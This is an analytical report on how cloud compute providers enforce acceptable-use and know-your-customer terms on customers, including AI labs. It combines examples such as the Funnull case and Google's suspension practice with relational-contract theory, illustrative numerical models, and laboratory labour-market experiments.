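# How cloud compute providers enforce acceptable-use and know-your-customer terms through their business relationships

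## Cloud compute, its terms of use and the means of enforcing them

In cloud computing, a company called a compute provider keeps computer hardware in its own data centres and rents it to customers, who access it over a network and pay for what they use. The largest providers, often called hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda mostly rent out chips for running artificial intelligence (AI). Customers range from individuals with a website to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some customers are resellers, which rent capacity from a provider and rent it out to their own customers.

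Cloud providers set terms of use, and their main sanction against a customer who breaks them is to stop providing the service. They can do this because a renter never takes possession of anything. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls this property excludability. Chips are physical goods, so their owner can withhold them from a particular person, which is much harder to do with data or an algorithm. There are also few providers. In 2023 the technology blog Interconnected counted a handful of American clouds that mattered for AI, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. It is less clear whether the threat of losing service changes what customers do, and this depends first on what they have rented.

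### Four ways to rent compute

The simplest arrangement is the self-service account. A customer accepts standard terms with a click and can then start machines at will. AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 requires a valid email address and form of payment to open an account. The provider controls the building, hardware, network and login system, while the customer controls the software and data it puts on the machines (AWS's terms for British public bodies divide control the same way). So the provider can remotely stop any or all of the customer's machines, but it does not ordinarily look at what they are doing.

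Training a large AI model requires a reserved cluster, a block of machines wired together so that they can work on one task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) contrasts on-demand machines, which providers bill by the second or the hour, with reserved ones, which customers book for days or months. It estimates that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. As with on-demand machines, the provider owns and runs the cluster and can withdraw machines or close the account. But if it evicts the customer, a very large block of hardware earns nothing until somebody else takes it. That loss is the provider's replacement cost. The customer bears a switching cost, which is the money, time and performance it loses by moving elsewhere.

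Frontier labs commonly pay for such capacity through a committed spend, a sum they contract to pay over several years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to pay Google at least $111.1 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a prospectus that Reuters saw and described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

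When an AI lab leases a whole data centre, several owners share the control that a cloud company has to itself. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune, describes one such programme, Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the site and electricity and handle day-to-day operation, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The chips may have a different owner. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes an October 2026 deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. An operator could cut the power, and a lessor could presumably reclaim its chips after a default. But neither has an obvious way to stop one objectionable job and leave the rest running, because Anthropic has written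 its own software for distributing work among the chips it uses. A financier whose income comes from the rent also has little reason to care what the tenant computes, as long as it is lawful.

The fourth arrangement is the sale of finished AI models through a cloud. The customer sends text to a model and receives an answer, without managing a machine. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all sell Claude this way, billing the customer and keeping a share, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) explains. The provider can withdraw one model from one customer without affecting the rest of the account. Heim, Fist and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer cannot decide what the hardware is used for, though they add that their proposals could extend to such services. The arrangement also matters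 to enforcement because the lab supplies models to the same cloud that supplies its compute, so a dispute over compute would put the cloud's own sales of the lab's models at risk.

### Acceptable use and identity

An acceptable-use policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the service. These lists can be short and general. For example, AWS's policy dated July 2021 forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violations of the rights of others, incitement to violence or terrorism, the sexual exploitation of children, and a few other things.

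Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, are the steps a provider takes to establish who its customers are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what a provider would verify about a buyer of large-scale compute: the buyer's identity, key personnel, stated purpose and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it.

Acceptable-use terms and know-your-customer terms depend on each other. In a hypothetical case, a firm rents ten servers and puts fake bank login pages on them, and the provider finds out and closes the account. If the provider asks new customers only for an email address and a card, the firm's owner can open another account the same afternoon, and the ban has delayed him by an hour or two. If the provider also checks who is behind each new account, it links the second application to him and rejects it. He must then use a borrowed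 or stolen name, or go to a competitor. Identity checks alone would not improve customers' behaviour if the provider never removed anybody.

Funnull, a network, rented IP addresses from large cloud providers and used them to route traffic to gambling and scam websites. *Infrastructure Laundering*, an investigation by the security firm Silent Push, reported that Amazon and Microsoft kept banning Funnull's addresses but new ones appeared every few weeks, probably through fraudulent or stolen accounts. Amazon replied that it had suspended all the accounts it knew of, and that Funnull had obtained its capacity by fraud and never paid for it (Krebs on Security, 2025). If Amazon is right about the payments, Funnull had no business relationship to lose. Only a check before granting access can restrain such a customer, because the threat of ending the relationship has no effect.

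Customer checks also have gaps. Interconnected noted that blacklisted companies already rent chips through subsidiaries and shell companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others or move to another country. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest applying the "enhanced due diligence" used by banks to the largest buyers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. Providers could afford to do this for a few dozen customers, but not for a million.

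Proposals differ on which customers to check. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would apply KYC only to direct purchasers of large amounts of AI compute, which they say would place almost no burden on consumers' privacy. Interconnected argued against a size threshold because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company running even a tiny job. Both positions are reasonable, but they address different risks. A size threshold suits the risk that somebody trains a dangerous model, which takes a great many chips, but it would miss a malicious customer using only ten servers. The usual objection to broader checks is privacy, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites critics who consider KYC for clouds incompatible with existing privacy rules.

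### From a warning to the end of the contract

Providers can stop a service in several ways, but they also have milder measures, the mildest of which is a warning. Google Cloud sends an abuse notice and expects the customer to correct the fault promptly. Starting with a warning makes sense because the customer is often a victim. Google says that unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, for instance, usually follows a leak of the customer's credentials. Customers who appeal must explain what caused the problem, what they have done about it and whether the conduct was intentional.

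A provider may next limit capacity. Heim, Fist and colleagues mention slowing a customer's access, reducing its compute, shutting down only the workload of concern, and fining the customer. Limiting capacity would hurt a lab in the middle of a training run far more than a firm with a website, because the run needs all of its chips at once.

Suspension cuts off all or part of a service while the contract continues. A partial suspension may stop a single project. As Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain, Google then shuts down everything running in that project, and after nine months marks the project for deletion. Full suspension has degrees as well. Google can suspend a user's cloud account, which closes all of that user's cloud projects but leaves Gmail working. It can suspend a billing account, which stops every resource that the account pays for. In the worst cases it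 disables the person's whole Google account, with photographs and documents included. (Google advises customers to give every project more than one owner, so that the loss of one person's account does not bring the project down.)

A provider can terminate the contract for a breach, or under a notice clause that requires no breach. AWS, for example, reserves the right to end its standard agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. A provider can also refuse to renew the contract when its term ends. This is gentler than termination because it requires no accusation and the customer keeps its machines until the agreed date, which gives it time to find others. For a lab that has built its plans around one provider's chips, non-renewal could still be the most damaging outcome if no other provider has capacity to rent out. It is also the hardest measure to observe from outside, because a refusal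 to renew over conduct looks the same as one over price.

The milder measures cost the provider little and are easy to reverse. The harsher ones lose it revenue, so a customer may doubt that the provider will use them. This doubt is small for a self-service account, whose revenue the provider would not miss, but it is the central difficulty in enforcing terms on a customer with a reserved cluster worth billions.

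### Why a provider acts

A provider that suspends a customer may be enforcing its own terms. It has commercial reasons to do so, because fraudulent accounts do not pay and abusive ones endanger its other customers. Amazon told Krebs on Security that, contrary to what Silent Push had implied, it had every reason to police its network aggressively.

The law may also require a provider to keep a customer out. Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN* recounts how the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull a few months after the first reports. From then on, American providers that kept Funnull out were obeying the law as well as their own policies. Legal duties of this kind were narrow when Heim, Fist and colleagues surveyed them in 2024. The US executive order then in force let the government require a provider to restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it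 did not explicitly authorize the government to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might later do harm.

The remaining reason is pressure without legal force, from a government, the provider's own staff or the press. In practice, this pressure can be hard to distinguish from legal duty. AWS's customer agreement lets it terminate at once to comply with the law "or requests of governmental entities", and a request need not be an order. Pressure can also make a provider more cautious about suspending customers. In 2018 an administrator at a company that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants complained publicly that Google had shut off its system without warning. eWeek reported that Google apologised within days, and 9to5Google reported that Google introduced a second human review before suspension and changed who could suspend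 an account.

The reason a provider cuts off a customer affects how much the case can prove. A provider can choose to overlook a breach of its own terms, so suspending a customer for one is evidence that it was willing to lose the business. It has no such choice when sanctions law requires the cut-off, so that cut-off, even if it is fully effective, is not evidence of whether the commercial relationship can discipline customers.

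### The four roles of a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim, Fist and colleagues published in March 2024, shaped much of the current discussion of providers as enforcers of AI rules. It describes four roles for providers. As securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. As record keeper, it keeps records of who used how much hardware and when, most of which it already collects for billing. As verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing roughly what they have declared. As enforcer, it restricts or withdraws compute when a customer breaks the state's rules or the provider's own terms of service.

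They found some of the roles more feasible than others. Keeping records and closing accounts are "highly feasible", and providers routinely do both. Identity checks on large customers are likely to work if they are rigorous enough. To cut off a particular AI model because of what it does, a provider would currently have to inspect the customer's code or data, which providers' terms generally rule out. Later proposals have built mostly on the verifying role. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors twice a year.

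Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledge a political risk in the scheme, which is that companies or governments controlling large concentrations of compute can abuse the power to withhold it. A gap in the scheme matters more for this report. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote mainly about what providers can technically do and what the law might require of them, and did not examine at length whether a provider would choose to act against a customer who brings in a large part of its revenue.

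To enforce its terms, a provider must first be able to detect a breach, although it rarely sees inside the customer's workloads. It must then be willing to act, even though it would lose the customer's payments and perhaps a product that it resells. Losing access must also matter to the customer, which it may not if the customer buys compute from several providers at once, a practice called multi-sourcing. Anthropic already does this, with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has nevertheless warned investors that its business could suffer if a third party curtailed or terminated its compute, and it expects demand for computing power to keep exceeding supply. In a market that tight, a lab that was cut off would struggle to find new machines, while the provider might rent out the old ones again within weeks.

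## Theory: when the threat to end business makes a customer comply

A customer deciding whether to break a provider's terms compares what it would gain now with what it would lose if the provider ended the service. Economists use the term "relational contract" for an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future business, not because a court would enforce it. Lawyers and economists developed the theory mainly for manufacturers, shops and franchises, usually with the buyer threatening to leave. In the cloud the seller makes the threat, but most of the reasoning still applies.

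### Why firms rely on future business

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and found that many firms planned their contracts carefully but then hardly referred to them. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelled orders expected to cancel freely and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law would also have made them pay the seller's lost profit. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers he asked about lawsuits had been through a trial over a contract. One purchasing agent explained that people who want to do business again do not "read legalistic contract clauses at each other". Macaulay warned that his sample could be biased, since nearly all of it came from companies with plants in Wisconsin, but 21 further interviews by his students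 gave similar results.

These firms mostly didn't need lawyers because they had other ways to hurt each other. A seller had leverage over a buyer if it owned a process the buyer needed, if few other firms could do the work, or if changing suppliers would take time and money. Shortages increased that leverage. Macaulay notes that after the Second World War, sellers were rationing goods, and buyers had to build up goodwill in advance. A lab looking for chips during a shortage is in much the same position. But he also observes that a buyer cannot push a supplier too far if the supplier is also one of its important customers. A cloud provider that resells a lab's models has a similar reason not to push the lab too far.

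Who made the decision within the company also mattered. Sales staff opposed holding customers to the letter of a contract because it was bad for customer relations, while financial controllers and outside lawyers tended to favour a stricter approach. Cloud providers probably have the same division, so a provider's willingness to cut off a large customer may depend on whether the account manager or the legal department makes the final decision.

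Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, explain that informal understandings can cover things that formal contracts cannot. A court can enforce only terms that the parties wrote down in advance and that an outsider can check afterwards. An informal understanding can also cover things that only the two firms can see, or that would have cost too much to specify. Even the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its union had important gaps, which informal agreements filled. Similarly, a provider that is fairly sure a customer is running a fraud can decline to renew the contract even if it cannot prove the fraud. But no outsider will enforce an informal understanding, so it must be self-enforcing, which means that each side must value the future relationship more than what it could gain by breaking its word today.

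### What the customer must have to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of lost business is enough by itself to make a firm keep its promises. They imagined a firm selling goods whose quality buyers cannot check before buying. No court enforces the firm's promises, its managers place no value on honesty, and buyers tell each other everything. The firm can sell shoddy goods at the full price once, and then every customer leaves.

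Even perfect publicity turns out not to be enough. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, the firm earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it loses nothing when its customers go. It will keep its promise only if the price exceeds its recoverable costs by a sufficient margin. Suppose honest selling brings a profit of *h* in every period and cheating brings *c* once. At an interest rate *r* per period, the honest profits are worth *h*/*r* today and the cheating profit *c*/(1 + *r*). Honesty pays if

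*c*/*h* < (1 + *r*)/*r*

At an interest rate of 5% the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times one period's honest profit. Klein and Leffler found an early version of the idea in Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because people entrusted them with precious metals.

In the cloud, the customer is the party that might cheat, so the threat to end business works only if the customer gains something extra from the relationship. It does if the compute is worth more to it than the price and it could not quickly get the same thing elsewhere. If any of ten providers would supply identical machines this afternoon at the same price, eviction would do the customer almost no harm, and its provider's acceptable-use policy would have little force. Competition between providers therefore weakens this sanction, though it is good for customers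 in most other respects. The alternative need not be very good to have this effect. Baker and colleagues show, for informal agreements inside a firm, that a mediocre fallback can make a better arrangement impossible, because somebody who breaks the agreement can use the fallback instead.

For the threat to work, the person who caused the loss must also be unable to escape it. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm which has lost its customers cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. This assumption fails in the cloud without identity checks, as it did with Funnull.

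A customer also has something to lose if it has sunk money into the relationship. Klein and Leffler give the example of a franchisor that leases land to its franchisee instead of letting it buy the land. If the franchisor ends the franchise, the franchisee must leave behind fixtures it paid for, and the prospect of that loss deters it from cheating. A lab that has rewritten its software for one cloud provider's own chips has made a comparable investment.

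### Hostages

Some investments of this kind are deliberate. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compares them to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which a party hands over something it would hate to lose so that the other side will trust it. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, presents a simple model of the idea, in which a buyer orders now and decides later whether to take delivery.

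In an invented example, a provider must first spend $10 million on equipment that suits only one customer, then $30 million to deliver the service. When the customer orders, it does not yet know what the service will be worth to it, and any value up to $100 million is equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the provider must charge $50 million to break even, because the customer will take delivery only half the time. At that price, the customer will refuse a service worth $45 million to it, even though delivery would cost only $30 million. Now suppose the customer forfeits $10 million if it cancels. The break-even price falls to $40 million, and the customer takes delivery whenever the service is worth more than $30 million to it. This $10 million hostage leaves the customer better off on average and the provider no worse off.

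A committed spend is similar to Williamson's hostage. It assures the provider that somebody will pay for the data centre, and in return the customer can expect a better price. Like the hostage, it secures payment rather than good conduct, but it would also discourage misuse if the customer had to forfeit the money when the provider terminated the contract for a breach.

Once a customer has handed over a hostage, the provider may be tempted to keep it. Williamson warns that a producer could seize one by "contriving breach or invoking a technicality". In his example, a king who must send away one of two daughters he loves equally does better to send the plainer one, because the other side has less reason to keep her. Money is the worst hostage by this test, because it is worth as much to the taker as to the giver. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) had already described the broader problem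 as opportunistic behaviour after the contract is signed, which economists often call hold-up. It threatens both parties to a large cloud contract. A lab that depends on one provider's chips may face new demands from that provider, and a provider that has built a cluster for one lab may face demands from the lab, including a demand to overlook a breach.

### A model of both sides

Two inequalities, one for the customer and one for the provider, combine these conditions. The figures are invented for illustration, and real switching costs could be very different.

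The customer complies if

*g* ≤ *q* · *a* · *L*

Here *g* is what the customer gains from a breach, *q* is the chance that the provider detects it, *a* is the chance that the provider then ends the service, and *L* is what the customer loses if it does. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The loss is

*L* = *S* + *u*(1 − *δ*<sup>T</sup>)/(1 − *δ*)

where *S* is the one-off cost of moving, *u* is the monthly surplus (what the compute is worth to the customer beyond its price), and *T* is the number of months the customer goes without. The discount factor *δ* makes later months count for less. For simplicity the replacement is as good as the old service and costs the same, so the losses stop after *T* months.

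Suppose that moving costs $5 million, the surplus is $10 million a month, the customer needs three months to find new machines, and *δ* is 0.99. The lost surplus is then $29.7 million and *L* is about $34.7 million. Suppose also that the provider detects one breach in five. If it acts on half of the breaches it detects, the expected penalty is about $3.5 million, and a customer that could gain $5 million from a breach will go ahead. If it acts on nine out of ten, the expected penalty rises to about $6.2 million and the customer complies. The customer starts to comply when *a* passes roughly 0.72. The customer decides based on what it believes *a* to be, so a provider that intends to be strict but has never shown it may gain nothing from that intention.

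The provider, for its part, acts on a breach if

*H* > *m*(1 − *δ*<sup>R</sup>)/(1 − *δ*) + *D*

where *H* is the harm it would suffer by tolerating the breach, *m* is its monthly margin on the customer, *R* is the number of months it needs to relet the capacity, and *D* is any damages it would have to pay. The harm might include legal trouble, bad publicity, damage to other customers and the encouragement that other customers would take from its leniency. With a margin of $4 million a month, reletting within one month costs the provider $4 million, and reletting after twelve months costs about $45 million. If tolerating the breach would do $10 million of harm and there are no damages to pay, the provider ends the service in the first case and puts up with the customer in the second.

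A customer cannot observe *H*, but it can make a reasonable guess at *m* and *R* because it knows what it pays and how many other firms are looking for chips. It can then estimate *a* from the provider's inequality and use that estimate in its own inequality. For a lab whose models the cloud resells, the provider's inequality understates the cost of ending business. A new tenant would replace the rent on the machines but might have no model to sell, so the provider could keep losing resale income long after the capacity is full again.

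### Shortage, multi-sourcing and committed spend

A shortage of compute strengthens the threat because it raises *T* and lowers *R*. The table compares a slack market with a tight one, with the other figures unchanged. The values of *a* are assumptions that reflect how much cheaper it is for the provider to act in a shortage.

| | Slack market | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Months until the customer finds a replacement (*T*) | 1 | 6 |
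| Customer's loss (*L*) | $15.0 million | $63.5 million |
| Months until the provider relets (*R*) | 12 | 1 |
| Provider's lost margin | $45.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Chance that the provider acts (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected penalty at *q* = 0.2 | $1.5 million | $11.4 million |

The expected penalty is more than seven times as high in the shortage, even though the provider's rules and its ability to detect breaches are the same. So a provider's enforcement record in one year may be a poor guide to another year if the market has changed in between.

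Multi-sourcing has the opposite effect. If the provider holds only 30% of the customer's work, and the moving cost and the surplus shrink in proportion, the expected penalty at *a* = 0.9 falls from $6.2 million to about $1.9 million, well below the $5 million gain. The provider may be readier to act because it has less revenue at stake, but even if it acted on every breach it detected, the expected penalty would be only about $2.1 million. To deter the breach at *a* = 0.9, the provider would have to detect more than half of all breaches instead of a fifth.

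The assumption that losses shrink in proportion is doubtful for some customers. If a lab in the middle of a training run loses a provider with 30% of its machines, the loss could delay a project that accounts for much more than 30% of the lab's surplus. The assumption is about right for a company that serves millions of small, separate requests. Macaulay's manufacturers used two suppliers so that one supplier's default would not stop the assembly line. A lab may use two providers for the same reason, with no intention of breaking the rules, and this would still weaken each provider's threat to end business.

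A committed spend can strengthen or weaken the threat of termination. If a customer still owes $100 million on its commitment and would have to pay it after a termination for breach, this adds $100 million to *L* and, at *q* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9, $18 million to the expected penalty. But if termination releases the customer from the commitment, and market prices have fallen since it signed, it may welcome termination.

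Falling prices also make it more expensive for the provider to drop the customer. Suppose the contract has 36 months to run and a new tenant would bring in $1 million a month less. The provider still finds a new tenant after one month, but it now loses the difference for the remaining 35 months. That loss is worth about $29 million and raises the total cost of ending the contract from $4 million to about $33 million, which gives the provider a strong reason to accept an apology instead.

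The risk of paying damages would make the provider still more cautious. Macaulay observes that once a manufacturer has ended a dealer's franchise, the dealer has no relationship left to protect and often has a large investment to recover. Suits by such dealers were perhaps the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts in his day. A lab that lost a cluster mid-contract would have at least as much reason to sue, so *D* is likely to matter most for the largest customers.

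### Using the terms as a pretext

A provider might also use a breach as an excuse to end service for another reason. Baker and colleagues credit Benjamin Klein with the argument that a change in circumstances can lead a firm to abandon an informal understanding by enforcing the letter of the written contract. For example, a provider may have tolerated a customer's minor violations of its acceptable-use policy for two years. If the market rent for chips then doubles, the provider may start enforcing the policy strictly so that it can end the contract and rent the chips to someone else at the higher price.

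A provider can gain a lot by evicting a customer who has done nothing wrong. Suppose again that 36 months remain and the provider can relet in one month, but a new tenant would now pay $2 million more a month. The extra income is worth about $59 million, and the month without rent costs $4 million, so the provider would gain about $55 million from the eviction. The right-hand side of the provider's inequality is then negative, and the provider will act even if *H* is zero.

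High damages (*D*) make a provider reluctant to act against a customer who has broken the rules, but they also protect a customer who has kept them. This would not be a problem if courts could always tell the two apart, because *D* would then apply only to wrongful evictions. Broad terms make it harder to tell them apart, because most large customers will have done something at some time that a lawyer could describe as a violation.

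The provider's reputation gives customers some protection too. A provider known for inventing breaches will find it harder to sign long contracts, and it risks losing the profit on all of them. Klein and Leffler's argument about the firm in their model applies equally to the provider. But in a severe shortage, customers may sign anyway because nobody else has machines to offer. A shortage therefore makes the threat most effective against misuse and also easiest for the provider to abuse.

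Williamson thought the risk of seizure especially great if the producer keeps the specialised equipment and can use it to enter the buyer's own market. A cloud company that develops its own AI models fits this description well and has a further motive, since it could use a rival's former chips at once, without looking for another customer. A lab can reduce the danger by owning more of its infrastructure, which would also remove part of its work from any provider's control. Baker and colleagues conclude that bringing supply inside the firm is efficient when supply prices vary widely, because it reduces the temptation to break informal promises.

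### Mistakes and known endings

Providers also make honest mistakes, as the operator of wind and solar plants that Google shut off in 2018 complained. Mistakes are obviously bad for their victims, but they also reduce deterrence, because they make good conduct less valuable. If a customer who keeps the rules has a chance *f* of losing the service anyway, whether by error or on a pretext, then complying removes only part of the risk, and the customer's condition becomes

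*g* ≤ (*q* · *a* − *f*) · *L*

In the stricter of the two original cases, the customer faced an 18% chance of termination if it broke the rules. If an innocent customer faces a 5% chance, the effective penalty falls from $6.2 million to $4.5 million, and the $5 million breach becomes worthwhile again. More sensitive monitoring can also weaken deterrence. If a new detection system raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises *f* from 1% to 15%, the provider catches 50% more offenders, but the effective penalty falls from $5.9 million to $4.2 million. Human review before suspension therefore has some value to the provider as well as the customer, even if it slows enforcement.

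A relationship with a known end date raises a different problem. Klein and Leffler point out that no price premium can keep a firm honest in its last period of business, since it has no later sales to lose. Buyers who foresee this will not trust the firm in that period. The period before it then becomes the last one that matters, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier period. This reasoning depends on everybody knowing the date, so trust can survive if they know only that the firm will close some day.

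Cloud customers often know when they will leave. A firm that has signed with a new provider and will move next month risks only one month's surplus, which is $10 million in the example, and the expected penalty at *a* = 0.9 is $1.8 million. A developer who rents a cluster for a single 90-day training run is in a similar position towards the end of the run. Once the developer has finished training and copied the model elsewhere, the provider can no longer withhold anything the project needs. The threat is therefore weak against misuse of the finished model, unless the developer expects to come back for more compute. Open-ended renewals help because neither side can say when the future business will stop being worth protecting, which is the reason Klein and Leffler give for firms with uncertain lives.

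### Milder sanctions

Termination destroys the relationship whose value gave the customer a reason to comply, so it would be surprising if it were always the best sanction. MacLeod surveys the literature on incomplete contracts and finds that, in general, Klein and Leffler's repeat-purchase mechanism is not the most efficient relational contract. The mechanism's efficiency depends heavily on the kind of good or service. He concludes that payment tied to performance and better law would work better in many situations.

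Under the model, a smaller penalty might work in the cloud. Suppose the provider suspends an offender for one month and then restores the service. The customer loses $10 million of surplus but does not have to move. If the provider does this every time it detects a breach, the expected penalty is $2 million. A threat to terminate produces the same expected penalty if the provider carries it out 29% of the time. So suspension deters better if customers believe the provider would terminate less often than that, which is plausible for a customer who brings in a large part of the provider's revenue. Suspension alone would not stop a $5 million breach, but the provider keeps the customer and can still threaten termination if the breach happens again.

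A deposit that the customer forfeits after a breach would be an even cheaper penalty for the provider, which would profit from imposing it. That gives the provider a strong reason to enforce its terms but also, as with Williamson's hostages, a reason to invent breaches. Paying the forfeited deposit to a third party would remove the incentive to invent breaches, but it would also weaken the incentive to enforce. Suspension carries less risk of invented breaches if the customer does not pay for the suspended month, because the provider then loses money too.

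### Joint action by providers

The threat would be far stronger if every other provider also refused an evicted customer. A customer who could never rent compute again would lose $10 million a month indefinitely. At the same discount factor, that loss is worth $1 billion today, so the expected penalty at *q* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9 would be $180 million. Klein and Leffler's cheating firm faces a similar penalty because all its buyers leave at once, without any agreement, since none of them wants shoddy goods. Cloud providers have no such shared reason to refuse an evicted customer, who would bring revenue to whichever provider accepted it. The temptation to accept is greatest in a slack market, when they all have idle machines.

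Providers could agree to refuse a particular customer, but such an agreement among competitors is a boycott, which competition law often forbids. On the economic side, Williamson remarks in a note on alliances that suppliers could combine against buyers with antisocial results. A safety purpose might not excuse a boycott, especially if some of the providers also compete with the customer in selling AI models, and few providers would want to test this in court over one customer. A law that required all providers to refuse the customer would avoid the problem.

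Sharing information is a more modest form of cooperation. The businessmen Macaulay studied did this constantly. Buyers who paid late risked a bad report from a credit-rating service, and sellers who let customers down became a subject of gossip at trade meetings and country clubs. Each firm decided for itself whether to deal with the offender. Cloud providers could report confirmed fraud to a common register and leave the decision to each member. This carries less legal risk than an agreement to refuse service, although competitors would still need to be careful about what they share.

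Any joint scheme also makes mistakes much more costly. In the example, a 5% chance of being wrongly cut off costs an innocent customer about $1.7 million if one provider terminates it and $50 million if all of them exclude it permanently. Faced with that risk, many legitimate companies would pay a lot to avoid depending on the cloud at all, so a register would need a way to correct its entries and an independent body to hear appeals.

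## Experiments and trade data on ended relationships and identity checks

Economists have tested whether the prospect of future business makes people keep their promises, using laboratory markets as well as surveys and records of real trade. The sums were far smaller than in the cloud, but in a laboratory researchers can add or remove the threat of lost business while holding everything else constant.

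### The threat of losing a partner

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up small labour markets in which the only penalty for poor work was losing future work. They later repeated the experiment with workers in short supply, and *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2011) reports both sets of results. In all, 493 students in Zurich took part, using neutral instructions about buyers, sellers and quality.

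Each of the original markets had seven firms, ten workers and 15 trading periods. In each period, a firm offered a wage of 1 to 100 points and requested an effort level from 1 to 10. It could make the offer to all workers or to one particular worker. The worker who accepted then chose an effort level, which did not have to match the firm's request.

The firm earned ten points for each unit of effort, minus the wage. The worker earned the wage minus the cost of effort, which rose from zero at the lowest level to 18 points at the highest. The highest effort created 82 points for the two to share, compared with 10 at the lowest. But because the wage was already fixed, a worker could always save up to 18 points by shirking. A worker without a job received 5 points for the period.

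In one version of the experiment, everyone kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could rehire a good worker and avoid a bad one. In another, the computer reshuffled the numbers every period, so no firm could recognise anyone. In a third, the computer enforced the effort the firm had asked for.

Average effort was 3.3 when firms could not recognise workers, 6.9 when they could, and 9.3 when the computer enforced it. The prospect of future business therefore closed about 60% of the gap between no enforcement and perfect enforcement. Brown and colleagues report that firms penalised poor work by ending the relationship. Workers had something to lose because the two sides shared the gains generously in lasting relationships.

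Effort fell sharply in the last few periods, as the theory of known endings predicts. But if all the players had been selfish and had known this about each other, effort should have been at its minimum from the first period. Brown and colleagues explain why it was higher by assuming that some workers are fair-minded and respond to a good wage with good work. A selfish worker then gains by imitating them as long as a good reputation brings better offers.

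The market with reshuffled numbers resembles a cloud without identity checks. A worker who shirked came back in the next period as a stranger, much as Funnull came back to Amazon and Microsoft with new accounts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that threatening to end business works only if there is some way to recognise offenders. But the Zurich firms did not have to verify identities, because nobody could forge the numbers.

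They also learned each worker's exact effort at the end of every period, so the chance of detection, *q* in the earlier model, was 1. A cloud provider often can't see a breach at all, so the laboratory result is closer to a best case for this sanction than to an estimate of its usual effect. The players were also individuals earning about 60 Swiss francs in two hours. A company that needs its lawyers and sales staff to agree may be slower to end a relationship than a student deciding alone.

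The pattern may not hold everywhere either. When researchers ran a similar game on tablets outside rich countries, some workers put in very little effort, and employers did not use their power to punish them. Wage offers did not depend on what a worker had done before. Each game lasted only five periods, which may have left too little future business to protect.

### When partners are easy to replace

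The follow-up had ten firms and seven workers, so a worker who lost one employer could easily find another. A cloud customer is in the same position when several providers have idle machines. The original markets had more workers than jobs, which corresponds to a shortage of compute.

| | Jobs scarce | Workers scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Effort when firms cannot recognise workers | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Effort when firms can rehire workers | 6.9 | 6.7 |
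| Effort when the computer enforces it | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Wage when firms can rehire workers | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Renewal offers that workers accepted | 98% | 72% |

The ability to rehire raised effort by 3.6 points when jobs were scarce but by only 1.8 when workers were scarce, which suggests that it matters how easily a worker can find another employer. Effort with rehiring was almost the same in both cases, but effort without it, shown in the first row of the table, was already higher when workers were scarce. Firms competing for workers had to pay more, and some workers responded to higher wages with more effort even when they would never recognise the firm again. Brown and colleagues conclude that this goodwill made up for the weaker threat of not being rehired.

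Goodwill of that kind is unreliable for a cloud provider. A company running a scam will not behave better because its provider gave it a discount. An honest company might, but its engineers probably don't know about the discount. The comparison between 3.6 and 1.8 is therefore more useful to a provider. It suggests that the threat of ending a relationship is about half as effective when customers can easily go elsewhere. This estimate is rough because each figure comes from four or five sessions per version, and different students played the two sets of markets, some of them years apart.

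When workers were scarce, firms were just as likely to make renewal depend on past effort as when jobs were scarce, and they offered a good worker a similar premium over the public wage, but workers left. Of those who turned down a renewal, 74% took an outside offer that paid at least as much. Most of those who moved for less money did so just after their old firm had cut its offer or failed to raise it. Relationships of six periods or more made up 23% of trades, compared with 45% when jobs were scarce, although the number of repeat trades varied so much from session to session that the overall drop could be due to chance.

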